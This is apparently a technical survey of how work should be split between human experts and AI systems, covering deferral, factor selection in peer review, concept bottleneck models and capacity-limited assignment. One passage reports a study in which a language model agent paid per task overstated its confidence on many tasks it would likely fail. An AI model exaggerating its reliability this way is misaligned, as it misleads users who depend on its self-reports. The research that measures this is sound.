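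In the construction, each point in the network becomes a human category. Each pair of categories has its own columns, in which the right answer for every other category is 0. If the two points are linked, their categories have the same right answers in these columns, so a machine can be right for both. If they aren't linked, the right answers are opposite, so the machine can't be right for both. The person does equally badly in every category, so her performance gives the designer no reason to prefer one to another. The best set for the machine to retain is therefore a largest clique.

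The proof requires a very particular pattern of answers, and many real problems may be easier. One easier kind arises when the right answer is the sum of a part that depends only on the human category and a part that depends only on the machine category:

$$y = u(C) + w(K).$$

For example, the type of damage might set a basic repair cost, to which local prices add a fixed amount. Suppose also that the human and machine categories are statistically independent. The person knows $u$ but not $w$, so her loss is the variance of $w$ in every category. The machine knows $w$ but not $u$, so its loss is the variance of $u$ across the categories it retains. If there are $h$ equally common categories and the machine retains $k$ of them, the team loss is

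$$\Big(1 - \frac{k}{h}\Big)\mathrm{Var}(w) + \frac{k}{h}\,\mathrm{Var}(u \mid R).$$

For each $k$, the designer needs the $k$ categories whose values of $u$ vary least. After sorting the categories by $u$, the designer only has to check unbroken runs, because if a set skips a value in the middle, replacing one of its outermost values with the skipped one reduces the variation. A thousand categories have about half a million such runs, which a computer can check quickly.

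In an invented example, four equally common categories have basic costs of 0, 2, 4 and 20, and the variance of $w$ is 25. If the machine retains all four, the team loss is 62.75, far worse than the loss of 25 if people decided every case. If the machine yields the category with a basic cost of 20, the team loss falls to 8.25. It yields that category only because its basic cost is so far from the others, since people are no better at it than at the rest.

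The problem is also manageable when either the person or the machine has access to few features. If the person has few, she has few categories, and the designer can try every set of them. If the machine has few, the designer can use a geometric method. Suppose the machine has only two categories, equally common within each human category. Its design then consists of two answers, which the designer can plot as a point on a plane. For each human category, the machines more accurate than the person are the points inside a circle, whose centre is the point given by that category's two right answers. The person hands over exactly the categories whose circles contain the machine's point.

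The circles divide the plane into regions, and people hand over the same categories to every machine in a region, so the designer needs to check only one set of categories per region. A thousand circles make at most 999,002 regions, compared with $2^{1000}$ sets of categories. But the number of regions can grow as fast as $h^m$, where $h$ is the number of human categories and $m$ is the number of machine categories. With three yes-or-no features the machine has eight categories, so for a thousand human categories the limit is $10^{24}$.

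Features that both parties see make the work easier, because the designer can split the problem by the values of those features and solve each part separately. The designer can also quickly check whether any machine could bring the team loss to zero. The machine would have to take every category in which the person is ever wrong, and the right answers in those categories would have to be the same within each column. In the four-by-four grid they aren't, since K1 contains both 8 and 0.

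### Redesigning the machine around its use

A designer who doesn't know the categories in advance can release a general machine, see what people use it for, and rebuild it for those cases. A company might launch a shopping agent for every kind of purchase, find that customers use it mainly for travel, and optimise the next version for travel. A machine can also specialise unintentionally when a company keeps retraining it on the cases it receives.

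The designer needs to know much less for this process, only the average right answer in each machine category among the cases people hand over. In the four-by-four grid, the process works in one step. People use the general machine for C1, C2 and C4, the designer rebuilds it for those categories, and the team loss falls from 54.5 to 5.33.

The process always stops, because there are finitely many possible sets and it never returns to one it has left. But it can stop too early. The following invented example has three equally common human categories and two equally common machine categories.

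| Category | Right answer in K1 | Right answer in K2 | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The general machine answers 3.33 in K1 and 4 in K2. Its loss is about 7.6 in B and C, so people hand those over, but about 30 in A, so they keep A themselves. The team loss is 13.4. When the designer rebuilds the machine for B and C, it answers 0 in K1 and 6 in K2, and the team loss falls to 8.3. People still keep A, where the new machine is even worse than the old one, and the process stops.

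A machine built for A alone would reduce the team loss to 6. People need the most help in A, but B and C outnumber it, so the first machine's answers were closer to the correct answers for B and C than to those for A. A designer could never find the better design from records of use, because people had no reason to hand over A to any machine they were offered. As with the retraining in the five-point example, the result depends on where the designer starts.

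Greenwood and colleagues tested the process on random problems in which the right answer was a weighted sum of independent yes-or-no features. Redesign reached the best machine in 39 per cent of 1,000 problems when the person and the machine each saw one feature, and in 52 per cent when each saw six. The success rate was highest, at 86 per cent, when the person saw one feature and the machine saw six, and lowest, at 26 per cent, when the person saw six and the machine saw one. In a related test, machines that fell short of the best were usually close to it when both parties saw many features.

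However, a designer with full knowledge can solve all these problems by sorting. The simulations don't show how well redesign would work on harder problems, or with people who misjudge whether the human or the machine is better.

### Machines designed to be used more

The company that builds the machine may not be trying to minimise the team loss. If it earns money for each case handed over, it would prefer to build a machine that people use in as many categories as possible.

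Greenwood and colleagues use an example with two categories on each side to show how much loss this can cause. In a version with specific numbers, the answer is an adjustment to a standard price, so it can be negative. The right adjustments are 0 and 1 in the first category and $-10$ and 10 in the second. On her own, the person has a loss of 0.25 in the first category and 100 in the second.

| Arrangement | Machine's answers | Categories people hand over | Average loss |
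|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | none | none | 50.1 |
| Machine built for both categories decides everything | −5, 5.5 | no choice | 22.6 |
| Machine designed to be used in both | 0, 1 | both | 45.3 |
| Best machine for the team | −10, 10 | the second | 0.125 |

People already do well in the first category, so they will hand it over only to a machine that is almost perfect at it. A company that wants people to use its machine in both categories must therefore keep the machine's answers close to 0 and 1. In the second category those answers are poor, but still slightly better than people's own, so people hand that category over too. Any machine that people would use in both categories gives a team loss of more than 40.

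The person in this example never loses by using the machine, since she hands over a category only when it outperforms her. But she is still harmed, because she gets a far worse machine than she could have had. This harm would be hard to notice, because the company could truthfully report that people use its machine for everything and that it outperforms them in every category.

A person may not know the machine's loss and may have to rely on what it reports about itself. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied an AI agent that earns a fee for every task a user hands over, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence. The user can instead do the task herself, which always works, but the effort is a bigger loss to her than the fee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to her, the effort of doing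 the task herself is a loss of 4, and the fee is 1. She should hand over the task if the agent's chance of success is above 70 per cent.

Arghal and colleagues analysed two rounds of this game and proved that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so the agent could exaggerate and collect the fee without damaging its reputation.

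They also put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that such reports destroy 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71 per cent occurs because the reports lack information the user needs, which she can't recover even if she knows exactly how the model exaggerates. These percentages depend on the payoffs and the two-round game, but they give an organisation reason to make its own measurements of the machine's errors in each category, especially if the supplier charges by use.

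### An extension to experts who disagree

Greenwood and colleagues model one expert, who always gives the same answer to cases she can't tell apart. The following extension, which isn't part of their work, adds the disagreement found among real experts.

Suppose that an expert deciding a case in category $C$ gives the best answer for the category, $\mu_C$, plus a random deviation $\varepsilon$. The deviation averages zero, has variance $v_C$ and is independent of the right answer. The expected human loss is then

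$$E\big[(\mu_C + \varepsilon - y)^2 \mid C\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid C) + v_C.$$

Disagreement therefore adds $v_C$ to the human loss in each category and leaves the machine's loss unchanged. The designer can choose $R$ with the same formula after adding $v_C$ to the variance of each yielded category. An organisation can estimate $v_C$ from pairs of experts' answers to the same cases, as it could for the earlier repair estimates.

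Variation in the right answers that neither the expert nor the machine can predict adds the same amount to both their losses, so it doesn't change which categories the machine should keep.

In the four-by-four grid, suppose experts vary only in C3, with variance $v$. If the machine leaves C3 to the experts, the team loss is $5.33 + v/4$. If it keeps all four categories, the team loss is 202. Keeping all four is better once $v$ exceeds about 787, and no other set does better than both of these. At that variance, the experts' answers in C3 have a standard deviation of about 28, while the right answer is always 40. The same variation in C1, C2 or C4 would not affect the best design, because people don't decide those cases.

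The threshold is higher than 590, the general machine's loss in C3. If $v$ is 700, the general machine does better than the experts there, but the team loss is 180 if the experts keep C3 and the designer builds the machine for the other three categories, compared with 202 if the general machine takes everything. The experts should keep C3 in this case, even though they do worse there, because the machine can serve the other three categories much better without it.

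A designer who adjusted the machine according to observed use could not find this arrangement. With $v$ at 700, people would hand all four categories to the general machine, and the designer would see no reason to change it. If the designer had started with the specialised machine, whose loss in C3 is 1,049, people would keep C3, and the designer would again see no reason for a change. Both designs are stable for any $v$ between 590 and 1,049, so usage alone can't show which is better.

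An organisation can also reduce the variation by averaging several experts' answers. With $n$ independent experts, $v$ falls to $v/n$. If $v$ is 1,600, a single expert should give up C3. With two experts per case, the effective variance is 800, still just above the threshold. With three it is 533, and leaving C3 to them gives a team loss of about 139, well below 202, but takes three times as much expert time on each C3 case.

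Averaging helps less when experts deviate in the same direction. If their deviations have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$v\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big).$$

With $v = 1{,}600$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this never falls below 800, so no number of experts would justify yielding C3. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the experts share.

Several of the model's assumptions limit how far this extension applies. An expert's knowledge in the model consists only of the category, so any variation within a category has to be noise. If she varies her answers because she has noticed something relevant about the case, the human loss is

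$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid C) + v_C - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, y \mid C),$$

where the covariance is positive when her deviations tend to follow the right answer. The variation can then make her more accurate, and an organisation that counted it all as noise would hand over too much. This can't happen in C3, where the right answer never varies, but it could easily happen in the other three rows.

The simple addition also depends on squared loss. If experts get a yes-or-no decision wrong with probability $e$, randomly reversing a share $q$ of their answers raises their error rate by $q(1 - 2e)$, which is less than $q$ whenever $e$ is above zero. If experts disagree because they want different things, the model has no right answer to measure loss against.

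The model also assumes a single set of categories and a single decision about each one. If experts group cases differently or disagree about which categories to hand over, some cases will reach a machine that wasn't built for them. Suppose some assessors hand over C3 by mistake in the original grid, with no variation in the experts' answers. The specialised machine does much worse on C3 cases than the general one, with a loss of 1,049 compared with 590. But it does so much better on the other three categories that the team is still better off with the specialised machine unless more than about 43 per cent of C3 cases go to it.

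## Which parts of a single judgment should stay with people?

When an assessor hands a category of claims to the machine, it decides every factor of each claim, including the factors it judges badly. The insurer could instead have the machine score every factor, ask an assessor about only one or two, and combine the answers into one payment.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out which factors to ask people about. In their framework, a language model scores every factor of every case, because its scores cost little, and people judge at most $n$ factors per case. A statistical model fitted to past cases then predicts the outcome from all the machine's scores and the human judgments. The prediction serves as a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision.

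### Choosing the questions

Let $y$ be the outcome, $A$ the machine's scores on all the factors, $Q$ the set of factors people are asked about, and $H_Q$ their judgments on those factors. Under squared loss, the best prediction is again an average, $E[y \mid A, H_Q]$, and its expected loss is the variance of $y$ that remains once $A$ and $H_Q$ are known. The total variance of $y$ splits into this remainder and the part that the prediction explains:

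$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid A, H_Q)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(E[y \mid A, H_Q]\big).$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on $Q$, so minimising the loss means choosing the $Q$ that makes the last term largest. With ten factors and three questions, there are 120 sets to compare.

A linear model makes the comparison simpler. For each factor $j$, regress the human judgment on the machine's scores and keep the residual $r_j$, the part of the judgment that the scores don't predict. The best prediction is then a fixed part based on the machine's scores, which is the same for every $Q$, plus a weighted sum of the residuals. Asking about the factors in $Q$ therefore explains an additional

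$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{j \in Q} b_j r_j\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is the weight of residual $j$ in the prediction. For a single factor, this is $b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_j)$, the squared weight of the human judgment times the variance that the machine's scores leave unexplained.

The table shows three invented factors that affect the payment on a claim for a flooded kitchen. Their residuals are uncorrelated.

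| Factor | Weight | Unexplained variance | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the policy covers the damage | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Condition of the kitchen before the flood | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of repairs | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the insurer can ask one question, it should ask about the policy. If it chose by weight alone, it would ask about the cost of repairs, which affects the payment most but is already predicted almost perfectly by the machine. If it chose by uncertainty alone, it would ask about the earlier condition of the kitchen, which the machine predicts badly but which has little effect on the payment. Asking about the policy reduces the expected squared error from 3.9 to 1.9, assuming these factors are the only source of error.

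When residuals are correlated, their separate values can't just be added together. Suppose the insurer also considers whether the claimant is honest and whether the receipts are genuine. In this invented case, each residual has a variance of 1 and a weight of 1 when both are known, and their correlation is 0.9. Asking about either one alone is worth 3.61, because the answer also reveals most of the other. Asking about both is worth only 3.8. If the insurer can ask two questions, it does better to ask about honesty and the cost of repairs, which together are worth 4.51, even though the cost of repairs alone is worth much less than either of the others.

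### Bias, flat scores and unreliable answers

The average gap between the machine's scores and people's scores is a poor guide to which questions to ask people. Suppose people score three papers 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 for originality. One machine scores them 4, 7 and 10, and another scores them 5, 5 and 5. Both differ from people by 2 points on average. But the first machine is always 2 points too high, so a regression on past cases can subtract the 2 and recover every human score, leaving no variance unexplained. The second machine has the right average but gives every paper the same score, so the full variance of 6 in the human scores remains unexplained. Asking people about originality is therefore useless with the first machine, but may be very useful with the second.

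Tan and colleagues treat human judgments as the ground truth for each factor. The formula still works if the judgments contain random noise, provided the organisation estimates the weights from answers like the ones it will receive. Suppose assessors' judgments about the policy include noise with a variance of 0.75, unrelated to anything else. The noise raises the unexplained variance from 0.5 to 1.25, which alone would make the question more valuable, but it also lowers the best weight on the answer from 2 to 0.8. Overall, the value of asking falls from 2 to 0.8, so the insurer should now ask about the earlier condition of the kitchen.

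### Ten factors in a conference paper

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on peer review, using 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. They divided the reviewer's judgment into ten factors, such as originality, clarity and reproducibility. Three low-cost language models scored papers on every factor. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all the papers, and GPT-4.1 scored 1,995 of them. The outcome was the average of the reviewers' overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

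The language models were poor reviewers on their own. When asked directly for an overall score, GPT-5-mini differed from the reviewers by about 1.87 points on average. It recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. A regression on its ten factor scores cut the average error to about 0.7 points, probably in part because a regression can correct for scores that are consistently too high.

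The next table shows what happened when the researchers added human judgments on three factors, chosen in different ways. All figures are mean absolute errors from ridge regression on papers left out of the fitting.

| Information used | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine scores only | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Plus three factors at random | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
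| Plus three with the largest weights | 0.564 | 0.607 | 0.682 |
| Plus three with the largest predicted human–machine gap | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.555 |
| Plus three by squared weight times unexplained variance | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.510 |
| All ten human factors, no machine scores | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.497 |

Using three factors chosen by the rule raised the error by at most 0.013 points compared with using all ten human factors, and slightly lowered it for GPT-5-mini. Choosing factors by weight alone was often worse than choosing them at random, perhaps because a factor can have a large weight even when the residual hardly varies on it. Ranking the factors one at a time did as well as comparing all 120 sets of three, so correlations between factors were not a problem here.

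The rule always chose the same three factors: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. An experienced editor might well have named them without any mathematics, and when the researchers tested a fixed list that began with these three, the results were identical. But the rule found the factors from data, which several plausible alternatives failed to do. It could be more useful for work whose important factors are less familiar.

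### Should the questions change from case to case?

Tan and colleagues also tried an adaptive rule, which uses the machine's scores on a paper to decide which factors to ask about. With two or three questions, its error was 0.010 to 0.028 points higher than the simpler rule's. Another version adapted only to the type of paper. For two of the three language models, it usually replaced originality with significance on theoretical papers. In 48 comparisons with the fixed list, this version was significantly better in 2 and significantly worse in 12.

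An adaptive rule can help only if the value of a question differs between cases. If the scores, judgments and outcomes followed a joint normal distribution, the unexplained variance would be the same for every case, and adapting would not help. Tan and colleagues therefore simulated three types of case, each with a different important factor for which the machine's score was useless. With two questions and 4,000 training cases, the adaptive rule had a squared error of 3.83, compared with 4.62 for the best fixed pair of questions.

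The adaptive rule's success in the simulation depended on how the researchers estimated the value of each question. Part of this value is the same for every question on a given case, but it varies so much between cases that it can obscure the differences between questions. The adaptive rule needed about 32,000 training cases to beat the fixed rule with one question when the researchers left this common part in, but only about 500 when they subtracted it. The same correction improved the adaptive rule on the real papers, but the fixed list still did better.

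### What the reviewers were never asked

The study's main weakness is that reviewers didn't score the ten factors themselves. A language model extracted the factor scores from existing reviews, entering a neutral 0.5 when a review didn't mention a factor. The reviewers' overall scores came from the same reviews, so a reviewer who disliked a paper would tend to lower both the factor scores and the overall score they were supposed to predict. Tan and colleagues say their error figures are therefore probably too optimistic.

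The results in the table also average the judgments of all of a paper's reviewers, typically three or four. A conference that followed the table would have to ask each reviewer its three questions. When the researchers instead used one randomly chosen reviewer's factor scores, all ten factors gave an error of 0.685 to 0.718 points. The machine's scores plus two factors from the same reviewer gave 0.632 to 0.708, which was better for every language model and both regression methods. The machine's scores partly compensated for the noise in one person's judgment.

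A stricter test used the factor scores from one review to predict the average score given by the other reviewers. In five of six comparisons, one reviewer's ten factor scores predicted that average less well than the machine's scores did. Adding all ten to the machine's scores lowered the error by only 0.016 to 0.043 points. The three factors selected with the rule still gave roughly nine tenths of that small improvement.

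Even a perfect result would show only that a few questions can reproduce the reviewers' scores, and those scores may be wrong about which papers are good. The study also doesn't show that the method saves time, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that it does. A reviewer has to read the paper before answering even one question.

### Factors that rarely matter

The rule never selected ethics and societal impact at the budgets studied. Only 1.6 to 3.8 per cent of reviews discussed it, so the extracted score was almost constant. Reviewers might have said more if asked, but the rule would still tend to pass over rare problems. Suppose one paper in a hundred has an ethical problem that should lower its score by 5 points, and the machine can't detect any of these problems. The value of asking a person about ethics is then $25 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 0.25, far below the 0.9 for the least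 valuable factor in the insurance table.

Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which factors people must always judge, and let the rule choose only among the rest. When they reserved one question for ethics, the error was within about 0.007 points of the rule's error with one question fewer. A conference with three questions can therefore reserve one for ethics by giving up one of the two factors it would have asked about after the evidence for the claims.

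### Correcting a machine's intermediate answers

Developers can also build a machine that decides in two stages, so that people can correct its judgments on single factors. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the first stage predicts concepts, which are factors that people understand, and the second uses them to predict the final answer. For a photograph of a bird, the first stage might predict its wing colour and beak shape, and the second its species. If a person corrects the wing colour, the second stage recalculates the species.

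In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) developed a way for such a model to choose which factors to ask about. Each factor's score is a weighted sum of the model's uncertainty about the factor and the factor's influence on the final answer, minus a weighted cost of asking. The method asks about the highest-scoring factor, updates the prediction, and repeats until the budget runs out. Because the score adds uncertainty and influence, a factor with no influence can still rank highly if the model is uncertain enough about it, whereas the rule of Tan and colleagues multiplies them and gives such a factor no value.

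This method outperformed competing methods by 5 to 10 per cent after five questions on photographs of birds and X-rays of chests and knees. The competitors included a fixed order of questions, which had been hard to beat in peer review. The fixed order may have been easier to beat here because a wing is hidden in one photograph and a beak in another, while a language model's single score for originality may not show when it is unreliable. However, Chauhan and colleagues took the answers from the reference labels, so their simulated helpers never made a mistake.

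Tan and colleagues give every paper the same number of questions. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also considers setting one limit on questions for a whole batch of cases. A hospital could then ask several questions about an unclear scan and none about an easy one. This requires the cases to be available together, while a fixed number per case also works when they arrive one by one.

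Correct information about the factors can turn a correct final answer into a wrong one. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adjusted a model's factor predictions using labels for each image. On a set of bird photographs, this corrected 60.7 per cent of the model's errors but made 9.9 per cent of its correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent. An organisation that allows such corrections should therefore measure their effect on the final answer as well as on the factors.

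### When people are wrong about the factors

In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that people's corrections are always right. Their model can defer to a person on each factor and again on the final answer. It uses the same rule as for deferring whole cases, except that each deferral adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to the loss. The ideal model therefore defers only when the machine's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than $\lambda$.

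They train the model with a sum of surrogate losses, one for each factor and one for the final answer. They prove that the sum is consistent if each part is consistent and the parts share no parameters. To meet this condition, a developer has to train the two stages separately, which usually lowers accuracy a little.

The loss counts mistakes on all factors equally, whether or not they affect the final answer. Suppose the machine is wrong about a bird's leg colour 30 per cent of the time, a person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Under this loss, the model should defer to the person even if leg colour is useless for identifying the species. Tan and colleagues avoid this by valuing each judgment only for what it adds to the final prediction. But Pugnana and colleagues compare both the machine and the person with a reference answer for each factor, so their model can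 learn to leave a factor to the machine when people are worse at judging it.

In one of their experiments, the factors were too coarse to distinguish some of the answers, such as deer from cats. With $\lambda$ set to zero, accuracy was 90.7 per cent when the model could defer only on factors, 91.9 per cent when it could defer only on the final answer, and 98.4 per cent when it could do both. Even perfect answers about the listed factors can't make up for a missing one. The same limit applies to the ten factors in the peer-review study.

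In another experiment, with bird photographs, the simulated people made mistakes on the factors but always identified the species correctly. Letting the model defer to them on factors gave no clear improvement over letting it defer only on the final answer. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even moderate noise in the factor labels used for training made predictions less accurate and human corrections less effective.

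Real experts would probably suit the method less well than the simulated ones. Someone who can't tell two species of sparrow apart may still describe a beak correctly, while a specialist may name the species at once and find questions about the beak a waste of time. Pugnana and colleagues assume that there is a single expert and that asking about a factor is as burdensome as asking for the final answer, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

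## How should scarce time be shared among several experts?

Even when a judgment is divided into factors, people can handle only a limited number of cases. In the invented insurance example, the best split gave people categories A and D, which together hold 500 claims. Suppose the assessors have time for only 250.

| Category people keep | People's mistakes | Machine's mistakes on the rest | Total | Error rate |
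|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 110 | 110 | 11% |
| A | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| D | 30 | 60 | 90 | 9% |

As with single cases, scarce experts should go where they improve most on the machine, even if they are more accurate elsewhere. People are most accurate on A, where they err on 4 per cent of claims, but the machine also does well there, so they make only 10 fewer mistakes than it would. On D they err three times as often, yet make 20 fewer mistakes than the machine would.

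If the assessors' hours are limited, rather than the number of decisions they can make, the improvement from each decision has to be divided by the time the decision takes. Suppose a claim in D takes half an hour and a claim in A takes ten minutes. An hour spent on D then prevents 0.16 mistakes and an hour on A prevents 0.24, so the assessors should start with A.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, express this principle as a shadow price, a constant that measures the value of a little more of a decision-maker's time. They give each decision-maker a fixed share of the cases and prove that the best rule subtracts each one's shadow price from their expected accuracy, then picks the highest result. Subtracting 5 percentage points for the assessors' time leaves them with 91 on A against the machine's 92, and 83 on D against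 the machine's 80, so they keep only D. Any shadow price between 4 and 8 points gives the same split.

Wu and colleagues treat the shares as exact targets. If people had to take exactly 75 per cent of the claims, they would also get category B, where the machine is better, and total mistakes would rise from 80 to 90. If an organisation's capacity is only an upper limit, it should leave the spare time unused or spend it on second opinions.

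### One decision-maker per case

With several experts, the organisation also has to choose who gets each case. Let $c_{ij}$ be the expected loss if decision-maker $j$ takes case $i$, with $j = 0$ for the machine. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ gets the case and 0 if not, and let $n_j$ be the number of cases expert $j$ can handle. The problem is

$$\min \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1 \ \text{for each case}, \qquad \sum_i a_{ij} \le n_j \ \text{for each expert}.$$

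Sending each case to the best expert who still has time can go wrong. In this invented example, each assessor has time for one claim.

| Chance of error | First assessor | Second assessor | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Claim 2 | 10% | 40% | 35% |

The first assessor is the best choice for both claims. If she takes claim 1 because it arrived first, claim 2 goes to the machine, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.40. If she takes claim 2 and her colleague takes claim 1, the expected number is 0.20. She improves on the machine by 25 points on either claim, but her colleague is nearly as good on claim 1. With several experts, each one should be compared with the best alternative that still has capacity, which may be another person.

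The machine is fixed here, so the loss on one case doesn't depend on who takes the others. Assigning the cases is therefore a version of the transportation problem, which computers can solve exactly and quickly, unlike the joint training problems described earlier.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, applied the idea to bank fraud before most of the current work on capacity. They used synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. One model flagged suspicious applications, and a team of nine simulated analysts and a classifier decided whether to reject them. The penalty was 1 for missing a fraud and between 0.011 and 0.285, depending on the scenario, for rejecting an honest applicant. The capacities were set at the assignment step rather than in training, so a manager could change them without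 retraining the system when an analyst took a day off.

In one scenario, where each false alarm carried a penalty of 0.057, the total penalty per 100 applications was 4.79 when every flagged application was rejected, 4.58 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an earlier deferral method and 3.4 with the new system. Over six scenarios, the new system reduced the penalty by 8.4 per cent on average and was significantly better than the earlier method in five.

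Alves and colleagues credit the gain to a single model of the whole team, which predicts whether a given analyst will be right about a given application. The earlier method had a separate model for each analyst. But it also sent each case to the highest-scoring analyst with room, while the new system planned whole batches, so some of the gain may come from the planning. The researchers also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the cases, because they wanted to test the system's predictions about every analyst. The costs therefore don't show what an organisation could achieve with no limit on the classifier's share.

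### Estimating each expert's errors

Solving the assignment problem requires an expected loss for every pairing of case and expert, but most organisations have only one expert's answer per case. An assessor who has made 4 mistakes on 20 flood claims has an observed error rate of 20 per cent, but an assessor with a true rate of 10 per cent would make 4 or more mistakes on 20 claims about 13 per cent of the time.

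A simple remedy is to combine her record with the team's. If she has judged $n_j$ cases with an observed error rate of $\bar e_j$, and the team's rate is $\bar e$, the estimate is

$$\hat e_j = \frac{n_j\,\bar e_j + k\,\bar e}{n_j + k},$$

where $k$ is the number of cases the team's average counts for. If the team's rate is 10 per cent and $k$ is 40, her estimate is 13.3 per cent. The more the experts really differ, the smaller $k$ should be. The team model of Alves and colleagues shares information between analysts in a more flexible way. It learned from about 2,900 past answers per analyst, with one randomly chosen analyst for each case.

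Ignoring the differences between experts can make good ones look useless. Suppose one assessor errs on 2 per cent of fire claims and 30 per cent of flood claims, and a colleague does the reverse. Their average is 16 per cent on both. If the machine errs on 10 per cent of each, an insurer that treats them as one average assessor gives every claim to the machine. If both assessors had enough time and each took the type of claim they judge well, the error rate would be 2 per cent. This better assignment is possible because the assessors differ, but in the pooled records their disagreement looks like random variation.

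Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, measured this loss with simulated experts. Their network takes a small sample of an expert's past answers, along with the correct answers, and predicts whether that expert would be right about a new case. They used these predictions to fill in missing expert answers, then trained a deferral system on the completed data. A new expert only has to supply a sample of answers, and the developer doesn't have to retrain the system. Half the experts in the tests were new to the system.

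The table gives accuracy in per cent when the researchers had about 100 answers per expert. Each expert was always right on about 80 per cent of the classes and always wrong on the rest.

| Images | Machine alone | Experts treated as one | Expert-specific, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 90.4 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 76.3 | 85.8 | 89.1 |
| Traffic signs | 74.8 | 90.2 | 92.9 |

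The difference was larger with weaker experts. When each expert knew only five of the ten classes of objects and animals, the team scored 3.8 points below the machine alone if the method treated them as one expert, and 4.9 points above it with the better expert-specific version. When each knew only two classes, every version did worse than the machine alone.

These experts suit the method unusually well because each is always right or always wrong about a given class. Ramgolam and colleagues say their approach needs a clean initial sample in which the expert treats similar cases consistently, which an assessor whose decisions vary at random would not provide.

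Training a deferral system also takes expert time, because standard methods ask every expert about every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* instead picks one expert at random for each case, then randomly decides whether to ask. It is more likely to ask when the deferral rules that still fit the data differ more in their loss for that expert. To avoid bias, it weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of being collected. If the method picks an expert with probability 0.5 and then asks with probability 0.4, the answer counts five times.

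On ten data sets, this was about as accurate as asking every expert. It seems to have needed 35 to 40 per cent as many queries with two experts, and under 30 per cent with more. The paper reports these figures as reductions, but they must be the shares that remained, because a limit of one query per case cuts queries by at least half when there are two experts. The experts were simulated, with one perfect specialist for each class. Such clear specialities make it easy to choose whom to ask, so real experts may require more queries.

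### One expert or several?

The assignment problem gives each case to one decision-maker, but an organisation could also have several experts vote on a case. Voting is usually a poor use of time while many cases still have no expert. Suppose that, for a certain type of claim, the machine errs 30 per cent of the time and each assessor errs 10 per cent of the time, independently. Three assessors working on separate claims prevent 0.6 mistakes on average, compared with only 0.27 if they all vote on one claim.

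Second opinions become worthwhile when people barely improve on the machine in the remaining cases. In category D, one assessor errs on 12 per cent of claims, and a majority of three independent assessors would err on 4 per cent. Each of the two extra opinions gains 4 points on average, the same as one assessor gains on a claim in A. An insurer with time for 500 decisions could use the second 250 equally well for extra opinions in D or for claims in A. If the assessors share some of their mistakes, the extra opinions gain less, and A is the better choice.

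Voting can also change whether people or the machine should decide a category of claims. In category B, one assessor errs on 10 per cent of claims and the machine on 6 per cent, but a majority vote of three independent assessors would be wrong on only 2.8 per cent, though each claim would then need three human decisions.

However, the best expert alone may do better than a majority vote. If she errs on 5 per cent of cases and two colleagues each err on 20 per cent, independently, their majority is wrong on 5.6 per cent. Giving her vote more weight than theirs combined would avoid this, but their votes would then never change the decision, so there would be no reason to ask them. To choose between one expert and several, the organisation can treat each possible panel as an additional decision-maker that uses some of every member's capacity. This makes the assignment problem harder to solve.

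### Why more experts can make training worse

Adding an expert can harm a system that learns the machine and the deferral rule together, though it can't harm an ideal assigner, which can leave the added expert idle. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the loss used in training.

The usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's method adds a "defer" answer for each expert. Its loss rewards the system for giving a high probability to the right answer and to each expert who was right. If six of eight experts are right about a case, the loss has seven such terms, so the case gets seven times the weight in training that it would get if no expert were right. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training puts too much weight on easy cases and too little on those where the choice of decision-maker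 matters.

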